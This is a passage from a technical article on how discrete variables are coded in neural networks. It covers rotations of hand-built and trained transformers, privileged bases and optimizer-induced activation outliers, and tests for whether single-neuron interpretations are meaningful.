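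Most of the weights only copy one variable's value into another's register. In the local code, the weights that copy y into x form an identity matrix between the two registers, and they still do in the semi-local code because both registers use the same filler vectors. In the fully distributed code they become $r_x^\top r_y \otimes I$, which spreads the copy over the whole state. With the simulator's 41 registers of 96 neurons, one such copy takes 96 nonzero weights in the local code and 161,376 in a distributed code whose role vectors have no zeros.

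### Matching a query to a key

One of the test prompts gives the example question "B V D E" with the answer "D E V B", followed by the new question "F G H V K L". The correct answer is "K L V F G H". The symbol V occurs in both questions, so it belongs to the template and not to the material that fills the template. One production finds such symbols. For the V in the new question, it looks for a position that passes four tests:

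- The position $n$ lies in the example's question.
- The position $N$ lies in the new question.
- Both positions hold the same symbol.
- Position $N$ is still in the parsing stage.

Even the tests that concern only $N$ are comparisons. The query holds the region that contains $N$, and every key holds the constant "new question".

The network scores each position by

$$\text{score} = \frac{q \cdot k}{\|q\|^2}.$$

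With one-hot values, the numerator counts the successful tests and the denominator counts all tests. The layer attends to the leftmost position whose score is exactly 1 and does nothing if there is none. A different symbol at $n$ gives a score of 0.75.

Rotation preserves dot products, so it leaves all of this intact. The rule that picks the leftmost perfect match is highly nonlinear, but it acts on the list of scores, which has one entry per position, and not on the activities of neurons.

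As the previous section noted, Smolensky and colleagues require only length 1 of the filler vectors, not orthogonality, when they treat distributed codes in Appendix C of their paper. With $m$ variables in the comparison, the score is then the average of $m$ cosines. If $m-1$ variables agree and the last pair has cosine $c$,

$$\text{score} = \frac{(m-1) + c}{m} = 1 - \frac{1-c}{m}.$$

This is below 1 for any two different unit vectors, so the test still works in principle. But the margin shrinks quickly when the filler vectors are similar. The most demanding production in the program compares nine variables, counting the flag for the parsing stage.

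| Variables compared | One mismatch, $c = 0$ | One mismatch, $c = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.975 |
| 9 | 0.889 | 0.989 |

One-hot vectors give whole numbers, which a computer handles exactly. Dense vectors introduce rounding errors, so a practical version would have to accept any score above some threshold between the worst near miss and 1. Ordinary transformers have a related difficulty because they use softmax attention instead of the exact test, and the ratio of two attention weights grows exponentially with the difference in their scores. A transformer would have to multiply its scores by ten to separate a near miss with $c = 0.9$ as sharply as one with $c = 0$.

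The relaxed requirement also doesn't cover every condition that the programming language allows. A production can test whether a variable has one of several values, such as L or R. The key then contains the sum of the patterns for L and R. If the filler vectors are orthonormal, either value contributes exactly 1 to the numerator. But if they only have length 1, a third value whose cosine with both L and R is 0.5 also contributes 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the network accepts it as a match.

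### Overwriting a value and cleaning up

After finding a match, the layer adds twice the retrieved value vector to the hidden state at $N$ and applies a clean-up operation called DATnorm:

$$o = \text{DATnorm}(i + 2v)$$

In each register separately, DATnorm sets the most active neuron to 1 and the others to 0. It leaves an empty register empty. If the x register holds (1, 0) and the value vector contributes (0, 1) with weight 2, the sum is (1, 2). DATnorm turns this into (0, 1), so the new value replaces the old one. Any weight above 1 would do the same. If the value vector has nothing in the x register, x keeps its old value.

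DATnorm compares the activities of individual neurons, and this is where an unrotated operation ruins the computation. In the semi-local code of the previous section, value 1 is (0.6, 0.8) and value 2 is (−0.8, 0.6). Overwriting value 1 with value 2 gives

$$(0.6,\ 0.8) + 2\,(-0.8,\ 0.6) = (-1,\ 2).$$

The original DATnorm would turn this into (0, 1), which is not the pattern for either value. Its dot product is 0.8 with the pattern for value 1 and 0.6 with the pattern for value 2, so a layer meant to write value 2 would leave a state that reads as value 1.

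Very few orthogonal maps commute with the original clean-up, DATnorm. DATnorm leaves each one-hot vector unchanged, so a map that commutes with it must send every one-hot vector to a vector of length 1 that DATnorm also leaves unchanged. Only one-hot vectors meet both conditions, so the map must be a reordering of neurons, and it must keep neurons of the same register together.

Appendix C offers two remedies. The first, in a footnote, is the rotated form of DATnorm, which reads out the filler vector for each variable, finds the closest entry in a dictionary of filler vectors, and writes that entry back. For the sum (−1, 2), the dot products with the two patterns are 1 and 2, the same as the activities in the local network, so the pattern for value 2 is the closest and the register becomes (−0.8, 0.6).

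This remedy can fail if the filler vectors are not orthogonal. For example, if the patterns for three values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), overwriting the first value with the second again gives the sum (1, 2). Its dot products with the three patterns are 1, 2 and 2.2, so the clean-up selects the third value instead of the second. To prevent this, the new value needs a weight above 3 here.

The second remedy, which Smolensky and colleagues prefer, needs no clean-up. It removes the old value explicitly and inserts the new one:

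$$T_{\text{new}} = T + r_x^\top\,(f_{\text{new}} - r_x T)$$

The product $r_xT$ is the current value of x, read out with its role vector. To change the distributed state for (1, 2) so that x has value 2, the network reads (0.6, 0.8) and computes the difference (−0.8, 0.6) − (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.4, −0.2). Its outer product with the role vector (0.71, 0.71) has two equal rows, (−0.99, −0.14). Adding them gives

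$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.14 & 0.99 \\ 0.99 & 0.14 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -0.99 & -0.14 \\ -0.99 & -0.14 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1.13 & 0.85 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is the pattern for (2, 2). The value of y comes through untouched because the two role vectors are orthogonal.

This update works for any filler vectors and erases everything the x register held before, including errors. But it changes the layer's design. In the original network, the retrieved vector depends only on position $n$. The term that removes the old value depends on position $N$, and it must take effect only when the layer has found a match, or x would lose its value even without one.

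### The condition "not equal"

Three productions contain an inequality, for example that the position is not the first one. In the local code, the key for "x is not 2" has a 0 at the neuron for value 2 and a 1 everywhere else in the register. With three values, it is (1, 0, 1). Its dot product with the one-hot vector for value 2 is 0, and with the other two it is 1. (If the query holds the inequality, its squared length no longer equals the number of tests. A register of 96 neurons adds 95 instead of 1, so the denominator has to count tests.)

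Smolensky and colleagues do not carry this condition over to distributed codes in their appendix, but the rotation supplies the answer. Let $s$ be the sum of all filler vectors. The key for "not value $j$" becomes $s - f_j$, the sum of all the other patterns. To test whether two variables differ, the local network multiplies one of them by a matrix with zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere. The rotated matrix is $s^\top s - I$. In the two-value example, $s = (-0.2, 1.4)$ and

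$$s^\top s - I = \begin{pmatrix} -0.96 & -0.28 \\ -0.28 & 0.96 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Applied to (0.6, 0.8), it gives (−0.8, 0.6), and the reverse. With only two values, "not 1" is simply "2".

This construction relies on the filler vectors being orthogonal, not just of length 1, because $s - f_j$ must have a dot product of 0 with $f_j$. If the filler vectors are linearly independent but not orthogonal, a matrix with the right scores still exists, but it uses the separate read-out vectors that such codes require.

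In their hypotheses about trained models, Smolensky and colleagues propose another way to express "not equal". They place a matrix $N$ between query and key to make equal values orthogonal, and write that it "can be any anti-symmetric matrix", meaning a matrix whose transpose is $-N$. Any such matrix meets the first half of the condition, that equal values never match. For every vector $f$, the product $f N f^\top$ is a single number, so it equals its own transpose, $f N^\top f^\top = -f N f^\top$, and must be 0.

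The other half fails, because exchanging two different values reverses the sign of the score: $g N f^\top = -f N g^\top$. With

$$N = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

the score is 1 if the query has value 1 and the key has value 2, and −1 if they are the other way round. A network that looks for a score of 1 would notice the difference in the first case and miss it in the second. The zero matrix is antisymmetric as well, and with it no pair would ever match. A true "not equal" has to be symmetric, and for orthonormal filler vectors the required scores leave $s^\top s - I$ as the only choice. A trained network might still get by with an antisymmetric matrix if a second attention head used $-N$ to catch the reversed pairs. Anyone who searches trained models for antisymmetric matrices, however, would be looking for the wrong signature of a general inequality test.

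### What the tests covered

Smolensky and colleagues ran their network on nine hand-written prompts, including the one with the letter V, and it completed all nine correctly. It also scored 100 percent on the first 1,000 examples from each of four sets of template tasks. One was an ordinary test set, and the other three differed from the training data in vocabulary or in the length or number of the parts that fill the template. Transformers that had learned the task from data struggled with those three sets.

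All of these runs used the one-hot code, the only one the software implements. This matters little for an exactly orthonormal code, because every score and every overwritten value provably corresponds to one in the tested network, apart from rounding. The successful runs are much weaker evidence for filler vectors that have length 1 but are not orthogonal, because the tested design relies on orthogonality for the conditions with several allowed values, the inequalities and the weight of 2 in the overwriting step.

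### ReLU and the maps that pass through it

Ordinary transformers and most other networks contain nonlinear functions that act on each neuron separately. The simplest is ReLU, which replaces negative activities with zero. One-hot vectors have no negative entries, so ReLU leaves the local code unchanged. In the semi-local code, ReLU also leaves (0.6, 0.8), the pattern for value 1, unchanged, but it turns (−0.8, 0.6) into (0, 0.6). The dot product of the two patterns rises from 0 to 0.48, so they are no longer orthogonal. The altered pattern is also closer to (0.6, 0.8) than to (−0.8, 0.6), with which its dot product is 0.36.

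The fully distributed code from the previous section does no better. ReLU turns the states (2, 1) and (2, 2) into (0, 0.99, 0, 0) and (0, 0.85, 0, 0), which both read as (1, 1). The other two states remain readable.

Godfrey and colleagues, in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), determined exactly which linear maps can pass through ReLU. They looked for the invertible matrices $A$ for which some matrix $B$ satisfies

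$$\text{ReLU}(Ax) = B\,\text{ReLU}(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

If there is a matrix $B$ such that applying $A$ before the nonlinearity has the same effect as applying $B$ after it, the next weight matrix can undo the change. They conclude that $A$ must have the form $PD$, where $P$ reorders the neurons and $D$ multiplies each by a positive number, and that $B$ then equals $A$.

A short argument shows why. Write $a_i$ for column $i$ of $A$ and $e_i$ for the one-hot vector of neuron $i$.

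1. Put $x = -e_i$. ReLU turns $x$ into zero, so $\text{ReLU}(-a_i)$ must be zero too, and column $i$ has no negative entries.
2. Put $x = e_i$. ReLU changes neither $e_i$ nor $a_i$, so $a_i = Be_i$, and therefore $A = B$.
3. Put $x = e_i - \lambda e_j$ with $\lambda$ positive and $j$ different from $i$. ReLU turns $x$ into $e_i$, so $\text{ReLU}(a_i - \lambda a_j) = a_i$. If columns $i$ and $j$ both had a positive entry in the same row, the left side would be smaller than the right side in that row.

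Each row of $A$ thus has at most one nonzero entry. Since $A$ is invertible, each row and each column has exactly one, and it is positive.

An orthogonal matrix has columns of length 1, so every factor in $D$ must be 1. The only orthogonal maps that commute with ReLU are therefore reorderings of the neurons. Four neurons can be reordered in 24 ways, whereas the orthogonal maps on four neurons form a family with six continuous parameters. Swapping neurons 3 and 4 of the local code commutes with ReLU, but rotating them into each other by even one degree does not, and neither does flipping the sign of a single neuron.

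Godfrey and colleagues also state the result geometrically. The permitted matrices are exactly those that map the set of positive neuron axes onto itself, so one can recover the axes from the matrices. Interpretability researchers call axes that an architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis.

Smoother nonlinear functions do not help much. According to *Relative Representations* (2024), Godfrey and colleagues also covered GELU and sigmoid, for which every permitted matrix is again a reordering combined with a separate scaling factor for each neuron. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) applies the result to comparisons between networks. A standard measure, orthogonal Procrustes, finds the rotation or reflection that best aligns the hidden states of two networks. For a ReLU layer, researchers can restrict the search to the maps that ReLU permits. Otherwise, two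 layers may be rated the same even though they cannot be exchanged without changing the computation.

### Why language models tolerate rotation

A language model contains many nonlinear functions, and yet its residual stream can rotate freely, because the nonlinear functions do not act on the residual stream directly. A feed-forward block reads the state $x$ through one weight matrix and writes its result through another:

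$$F(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$$

A block adds $F(x) = W_{\text{out}}\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$ to the stream $x$, where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. If the stream carries $Qx$ instead, replacing $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$ undoes the rotation before $\sigma$ acts, and replacing $W_{\text{out}}$ with $QW_{\text{out}}$ restores it afterwards. The neurons inside the block have the same activities as before, and the block adds $QF(x)$ to $Qx$, which gives $Q(x + F(x))$. The matrices that put words into the stream and read predictions out of it can be adjusted for the rotation in the same way.

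The attention heads also read and write through matrices, so the argument covers them too. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) adds that the queries and keys within a block can have their own rotation, different from the stream's. Their dot products stay the same as long as both get the same rotation. The hand-built transformer allows less freedom in choosing rotations because it uses a single space for its hidden states, queries, keys and values.

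One operation does act on the residual stream directly. Before each block, the model normalizes the state, and many models use RMSNorm for this. Apart from a constant factor, it divides the state by its length and then multiplies each neuron by a learned factor, called a gain. Ashkboos and colleagues, in *SliceGPT* (2024), base their method on the fact that the division commutes with every orthogonal map:

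$$\frac{Qx}{\|Qx\|} = Q\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}$$

They conclude that any orthogonal matrix can transform the states between blocks without changing the model's output. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) points out that this result does not extend to invertible matrices in general, because these change the lengths of different vectors by different factors.

RMSNorm, introduced in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), multiplies each neuron's activation by its own gain, and this scaling does not commute with rotation. *QuaRot* (2024) therefore merges the gains into the neighbouring weight matrices before rotating. If $G$ is the diagonal matrix of gains, the next block uses $W_{\text{in}}G$ in place of $W_{\text{in}}$. *Privacy from Symmetry* avoids the problem by using a version of RMSNorm with a single gain for all neurons.

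RMSNorm has the same effect on all three codes for discrete variables. A state with $k$ variables set has length $\sqrt{k}$ in each code, so after normalization each variable's reading is $1/\sqrt{k}$ times its filler vector. The reading has length 1 when one variable is set and 0.5 when four are set. Normalization doesn't change the reading's direction, so it preserves the value.

LayerNorm, an older kind of normalization, subtracts the average activity from every neuron and then divides by the standard deviation. The subtraction removes the part of a pattern that lies along the direction in which all neurons are equally active, and a rotation moves this direction. With two neurons, LayerNorm sends the one-hot patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which remain distinct. The dense patterns (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) become (−0.1, 0.1) and (−0.7, 0.7) after the subtraction. The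 division turns both into (−1, 1), so the network can no longer distinguish value 1 from value 2.

SliceGPT solves this by converting the network before rotating it. Subtracting the average is a linear map, $C = I - \tfrac{1}{D}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, where $D$ is the number of neurons and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Multiplying the word embeddings and every $W_{\text{out}}$ by $C$ gives everything that enters the residual stream an average of zero. LayerNorm's subtraction then changes nothing, so LayerNorm is equivalent to RMSNorm. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) relies on the same conversion and stresses that the nonlinear functions inside the blocks need not commute with the rotation.

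Residual connections carry the state past each block unchanged, so all blocks also have to use the same rotation. If one block uses $Q_1$ and the next uses $Q_2$, the connection between them has to multiply the state by $Q_2Q_1^\top$.

Engineers use this freedom because some methods for compressing a trained model depend on its axes. SliceGPT deletes whole rows and columns of the weight matrices. This works for the same reason that four states fit into three neurons in the previous section, though in a language model the discarded directions are rarely completely empty. QuaRot stores numbers with 4 bits, which allows only 16 levels. The state (8, 0) needs levels that reach 8, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives (5.66, 5.66), so the levels can be closer together. Rounding acts on each neuron separately, as ReLU does, so it can degrade one model more than another that had identical outputs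 before rounding.

Later methods choose the rotation to suit a particular purpose. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) searches for the orthogonal maps that make the weight matrices easiest to compress and treats SliceGPT as a special case. *La RoSA* (2025) rotates the states so that the model can skip many small activities, and merges the rotation into the weights to avoid extra computation at run time. In all these methods, the rotation itself does not reduce accuracy in exact arithmetic, so any loss comes from the deletion or rounding that follows.

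*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* uses the same symmetry to derive a limit on how much of a model's weights an outsider can recover from its responses. A model and its rotated copy respond identically to every input, so an outsider cannot tell from queries which one is running. A language model with a fully local code in its residual stream would therefore have a rotated copy with a fully distributed code and the same responses, though training, which can be sensitive to the axes, may make one of them much more likely to arise.

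## Checking whether training treats the codes alike

Two copies of a network that differ only by a rotation give the same outputs, but further training can make their outputs differ. A training step computes the gradient, which lists how strongly the loss (the error to be reduced) responds to each weight, and then adjusts the weights. If the adjustment doesn't depend on which directions are the neuron axes, the copies continue to differ only by a rotation. Plain gradient descent meets this condition, but several common additions to it don't.

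### Gradient descent carries the rotation along

Let $x$ be an input in the one-hot code and $W$ the weights of the first layer, which passes $h = Wx$ to the rest of the network. A second network receives $Qx$ and starts with the weights $WQ^\top$. It computes $WQ^\top Qx = Wx$, so $h$, the output and the loss are the same in both.

Write $\delta$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to $h$, which is also the same in both. The gradient for the first network's weights is $G = \delta x^\top$. For the second network's weights, it is $\delta (Qx)^\top = GQ^\top$. A step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore gives

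$$WQ^\top - \eta\, GQ^\top = (W - \eta\, G)\,Q^\top.$$

The second network's weights are again a rotated copy of the first network's, so the same argument applies at every step. It also applies to gradients averaged over many examples and to momentum (a running average of past gradients), because both are weighted sums of gradients.

In practice, nobody rotates the starting weights to match the inputs. If the weights are drawn independently from one normal distribution centred on zero, $WQ^\top$ has the same distribution as $W$, so the two codes do equally well on average over many runs, though single runs differ. Rotation can change the distribution of weights drawn uniformly from an interval, another common choice.

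The same reasoning applies to a transformer's residual stream. Matrices that read from the stream have the gradient $GQ^\top$ in the rotated copy, and matrices that write to it have $QG$.

### What breaks the symmetry

Suppose a network detects value 1 with the weights (1, 0) in the local code and (0.6, 0.8) in a dense one, whose pattern for value 2 is (−0.8, 0.6). An L2 penalty adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss. This sum is 1 for both detectors, so L2 preserves the symmetry. An L1 penalty adds the sum of the absolute values, which is 1 for the local detector and 1.4 for the dense one. L1 therefore favours weights that line up with the axes.

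Dropout sets the outputs of randomly chosen neurons to zero during training. This puts the local detector at a disadvantage because its response varies more than the dense detector's. If dropout zeroes each neuron with probability one half and doubles the outputs of the rest, the local detector's response to value 1 is either 0 or 2, with a variance of 1. The dense detector's response can be 0, 0.72, 1.28 or 2, with a variance of 0.54.

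Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. On the first step, only the sign of each gradient entry matters. The gradient (1, 0) gives a step proportional to (1, 0), but its rotated counterpart (0.6, 0.8) gives one proportional to (1, 1). The step (1, 1) has a dot product of 1.4 with the pattern for value 1 and −0.2 with the pattern for value 2. Training on an example with value 1 therefore also changes the dense network's response to value 2, which does not happen in the local network.

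### Learning that two letters are the same

These symmetries limit what a network can learn about values it has never seen. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper, 2021) gives an example with two-letter words. Told that AA, GG, LL and MM are good and that AG, LM, GL and MA are bad, most people say at once that YY is good and YZ is bad, although the training words contain neither Y nor Z.

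Their theorem concerns a transformation $\tau$ of the inputs. If $\tau$ leaves the training data $D$ unchanged, and if transforming both the training data and the test word $w$ never changes the rating $L$ that the learner gives, then

$$L(D, \tau(w)) = L(\tau(D), \tau(w)) = L(D, w).$$

Here $\tau$ exchanges Y and Z in the second position only. No training word contains either letter, so $\tau$ leaves the training data unchanged, but it turns YY into YZ. The learner therefore has to rate the two words equally. If a network starts from random weights, its ratings of the two words have the same distribution across runs, though a single run may favour either word by chance.

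With one-hot letters, exchanging Y and Z only swaps two neurons. Gradient descent, Adam and both penalties all treat neurons interchangeably, so the theorem applies to all of them. For a random orthonormal code, let $y$ and $z$ be the patterns of the two letters. The matrix

$$H = I - (y - z)(y - z)^\top$$

exchanges them and leaves every pattern orthogonal to both where it was. It is a reflection, and therefore an orthogonal map. Under gradient descent, with or without an L2 penalty, a dense orthonormal code thus fails just as the one-hot code does. Under Adam or L1, the proof no longer covers the dense code, because $H$ generally does more than reorder neurons and flip signs.

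In experiments by Brugiapaglia and colleagues, networks trained on one-hot letters did not generalize to new letters, but networks trained on a distributed encoding partly did. They also tested pairs of handwritten digits and found similar obstacles for several practical learning methods that their theorems don't strictly cover.

The Gram criterion from the section on constructing the codes shows which distributed encodings can help. An orthogonal map that turns $y$ into $z$ and fixes every training letter exists exactly when $y$ and $z$ have the same length and the same dot product with each training letter. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a code in which, say, A overlaps more with Y than with Z. The patterns (1, 0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1) overlap, but every pair has the same dot product, 1, so they help no more than orthogonal patterns do. Generalization to new values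 requires uneven overlap between value vectors, which spreading a value over many neurons doesn't by itself provide.

A network may not learn the rule even when the codes overlap unevenly. Brugiapaglia and colleagues construct adversarial examples for such codes. One can, for instance, replace the second Y of YY with a different vector that has the same length and the same dot products with all training letters. The network then has no basis for rating this mismatched pair lower than YY.

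Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, measured a related benefit of learned vectors over one-hot vectors when messages are noisy. One simulated agent sent another a vector with nine entries to tell it which of nine landmarks to approach. Without noise, the median reward was −66 with one-hot vectors and −65 with learned vectors (closer to zero is better). With noise, it fell to −132 with one-hot vectors but only to −100 with learned vectors. The agents had learned similar vectors for neighbouring landmarks, so a misread message still directed the receiver to somewhere near the target.

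*Learning with Hidden Factorial Structure* (Arnal, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2024) considers, by contrast, new combinations of familiar values, with inputs coded as a sum of one vector per variable, as in all three codes here. If each output depends on only one variable, a network that can read out the variables can handle an unseen combination as long as each value appeared in some other combination during training. This kind of generalization isn't possible if every combination has its own randomly initialized vector.

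A suitable architecture can also let a network generalize without overlap. The matching step of the hand-built transformer detects a repeated symbol even if the symbol is new. In a task Marcus introduced in 1998, a network learns to copy binary numbers from even examples only. Standard feedforward networks fail on odd numbers because their training examples never have a 1 in the last position. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) attributes this failure to the networks' lack of a bias towards applying the same copying operation at every position, and proposes changing the architecture to make use of that regularity.

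### Special axes in the residual stream

In these experiments, the researchers chose the input code, whereas a language model learns its own code in the residual stream. If training were fully symmetric, that code would have a random orientation, and with thousands of neurons, a randomly oriented code is practically always dense. Any alignment with the neuron axes must therefore come from something that breaks the symmetry.

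*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) looked for such alignment in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 neurons in its residual stream. Tim Dettmers had found that a few neurons in large transformers reach values up to 20 times those of any other. In the smaller model, a typical layer had 20 to 60 neurons that exceeded an absolute value of 6 at least once in a test batch.

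To avoid an arbitrary threshold, they measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{mean of } (x_i - \mu)^4}{\big(\text{mean of } (x_i - \mu)^2\big)^2}$$

Here the $x_i$ are the activities of all neurons in one hidden state and $\mu$ is their mean. The entries of a random direction in a high-dimensional space are close to normally distributed, which gives a kurtosis of 3. The model's states had far higher kurtosis, and randomly rotating the same states lowered it to almost exactly 3.

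Kurtosis detects neurons that stand for single values, but not registers. If every 96-neuron register of the hand-built transformer holds a one-hot value, the kurtosis is 94. A semi-local code with random dense patterns has a kurtosis of about 3, like a fully distributed one. High kurtosis doesn't prove that a code is local, either, because a single neuron that is large for every input can produce it without representing the value of any variable.

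Elhage and colleagues then eliminated possible causes one at a time. When they replaced LayerNorm with a version that subtracts no mean and has a single gain, the tails stayed as heavy or became slightly heavier. Rotating the trained model only slightly changed its loss of about 3.02, so rounding errors in the forward pass were not responsible.

In their most informative experiment, they placed fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers during training. In one model, all layers used the same rotation. Its stream had a kurtosis of 3, but the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers stored their weights. In another model, every connection to the stream had its own rotation, and the tails almost disappeared. Both models learned as well as the original. The special axes thus arise when all layers share the same coordinates, and the model doesn't need these axes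 to perform well. Adam remained the most likely cause, though Elhage and colleagues said they had not proved its role.

Caples and Neuhaus tested this suspicion in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* (2024). They reproduced the outliers in a 12-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. When they replaced Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the special axes disappeared. The SGD model may have lacked them only because it had learned less.

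### Rotating the optimizer

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, addressed that doubt with OrthoAdam, an optimizer that rotates each gradient with a fixed random orthogonal matrix, applies Adam's scaling in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the resulting step back. The optimizer still has preferred axes, but they no longer coincide with the neurons. The comparison used GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters, a single gain per normalization layer, and a modified softmax that lets an attention head attend to nothing.

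| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

The SGD models trained eight times as long as the others. OrthoAdam matched Adam's predictions almost exactly without producing outliers, so poor learning can't explain their absence. The result also held for a larger model with 1.4 billion parameters, where OrthoAdam and the modified softmax together reduced the kurtosis at positions after the first from 351.9 to 3.0 without worsening perplexity.

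The optimizer is only one cause. When Kaul and colleagues kept OrthoAdam but restored a separate normalization gain for each neuron, the kurtosis rose to 380.9. That fits the symmetry argument, because separate gains single out the neuron axes. Restoring the ordinary softmax raised it to 323.0, which is harder to explain because softmax weighs positions in the text and doesn't act on individual neurons. It could make the state at some positions very large, but something else would have to align that state with a few neurons.

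### Training without outliers

In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) used Muon, an optimizer that has no preferred axes for the weight matrices it updates. Muon factors the gradient (averaged over recent steps) as $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ is diagonal and $U$ and $V$ have orthonormal columns, then drops $\Sigma$ to get the update direction $UV^\top$. In a network rotated by $Q$, the gradient is $GQ^\top = U\Sigma(QV)^\top$, so the update direction is $UV^\top Q^\top$, which is the original one rotated in the same way.

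Park and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (pieces of text) and found that changing the optimizer from Adam to Muon only reduced excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) from 1,818.56 to 1,575.12. Their Muon setup still used Adam for the word embeddings, because that is faster, and its normalization layers still had a gain for every neuron. They therefore gave each normalization layer a single gain instead and added a learned matrix that spreads the embeddings' outliers over many neurons. Either change alone left the excess kurtosis at 66.69 or more, but making both reduced it to 0.04.

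It stayed close to zero in a run on one trillion tokens, which took only 2 percent longer than training with Adam. After rounding to 4 bits, this model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, against 26.5 for the model trained with Adam. Its attention heads still concentrated on the first tokens, as they do under an ordinary softmax, so this concentration does not by itself produce outliers. That makes the jump to 323.0 under OrthoAdam more puzzling, and the two experiments differ in too many ways for comparing them to explain it.

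Changes to the architecture can also suppress outliers. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) reports that its modified architecture kept kurtosis orders of magnitude below that of a standard Llama model throughout a run on 420 billion tokens. According to *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026), models use outliers to rescale their activations. A very large entry lengthens the hidden state, so normalization shrinks all the other entries. In the same study, activations stayed small throughout training in 24-billion-parameter models with a learned gate that does this rescaling directly.

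The optimizer could also play a role under this account, because an outlier's size and direction need separate explanations. A large component would lengthen the state equally well in any direction. But a separate gain for each neuron can remove that component after normalization only if it lies on a neuron axis, which may be why such gains bring the special axes back even under OrthoAdam.

The axes also take time to become fixed. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) found short-lived spikes that moved between neurons at step 400, but persistent outliers in fixed neurons by step 15,000. Switching optimizers after pre-training may therefore be too late to have much effect. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), Muon gave a lower activation kurtosis than Adam on four benchmarks, but the differences were small.

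## Deciding whether a reading of single neurons is meaningful

A ReLU layer has special axes by design, and Adam can give the residual stream special axes too. No single conclusion about neurons therefore holds for a whole network, so each reading needs its own check. The procedure below starts with the test that takes the least work.

1. Find out what acts on the neuron. If a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, rotating the axes would change what the network computes. If the network only writes to the neuron and reads from it through weight matrices, a rotated copy would behave identically, and only training can have given this axis a meaning.
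2. Repeat the reading in randomly rotated axes. If the best rotated axis fits the label as well as the neuron does, the reading describes the layer and not the neuron.
3. Change the neuron alone, and check whether the network's behaviour changes as the label predicts.

### A false detector of inequality

In the example from the section on constructing the codes, neuron 3 of the fully distributed code could be mistaken for a detector of "x differs from y". Its activation is 0 when x and y are equal, 0.99 for (1, 2) and −0.99 for (2, 1).

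The one-hot network contains the same signal. Subtracting its neuron for y = 1 from its neuron for x = 1 and multiplying by 0.99 gives the activity of neuron 3 in every state. No weighted sum of one-hot neurons, including this one, can test for inequality. Any such sum has the same total over the states (1, 1) and (2, 2) as over (1, 2) and (2, 1), but a detector that outputs 0 for equal values and 1 for unequal ones would have totals of 0 and 2. Neuron 3 meets the constraint only because its values in the unequal states, 0.99 and −0.99, cancel. It can serve as a detector only if a later operation treats the two signs alike, for instance by taking the absolute value, and in that case the label is correct. If the network only passes the neuron through weight matrices, the rotated network computes nothing that the one-hot network doesn't.

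Whether rotated axes expose the mistake depends on how the observer scores an axis. Hardly any random axis is exactly silent for equal values and active for unequal ones, so neuron 3 looks special by that score. The observer could instead measure how far each activity lies from the neuron's average. In the background section's distributed code, which used different role vectors, neuron 1 had activities of 1.12, 0, 0.28 and −0.84 in the same four states. Their average is 0.14, and their distances from it are 0.98, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.98, which separate equal from unequal values perfectly. Almost any axis does this, because the value of x shifts its activity by $\pm a$ and the value of y shifts it by $\pm b$, so the distance from the average is $|a+b|$ when the values are equal and $|a-b|$ when they differ.

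If we silence neuron 3 in the state (1, 2), the role vectors read out (−0.1, 0.8) for x and (−0.1, 0.6) for y. The reading for x has a dot product of 0.58 with the pattern for value 1 and 0.56 with the pattern for value 2. For y, the dot products are 0.42 and 0.44. The network still reads x = 1 and y = 2, though each margin has shrunk from 1 to 0.02. Forcing neuron 3 to 0.99 in the state (1, 1) likewise leaves both values at 1. Neither change to neuron 3, the supposed inequality detector, alters whether the network reads x and y as equal.

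A later layer that compares x with y by a dot product complicates this result. Silencing neuron 3 in (1, 2) raises the comparison score from 0 to 0.49, and forcing it to 0.99 in (1, 1) lowers the score from 1 to 0.51. A rule that requires a perfect match would output "unequal" in both cases, so the label predicts the effect of forcing the neuron but not of silencing it.

### Before and after the mixing matrix

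In a transformer's feed-forward block, which interpretability researchers usually call the MLP, the inner neurons come directly after a nonlinearity. The matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ then mixes their activities into the block's output, which is added to the freely rotatable residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares how many neurons a researcher needs before and after that matrix to account for one behaviour.

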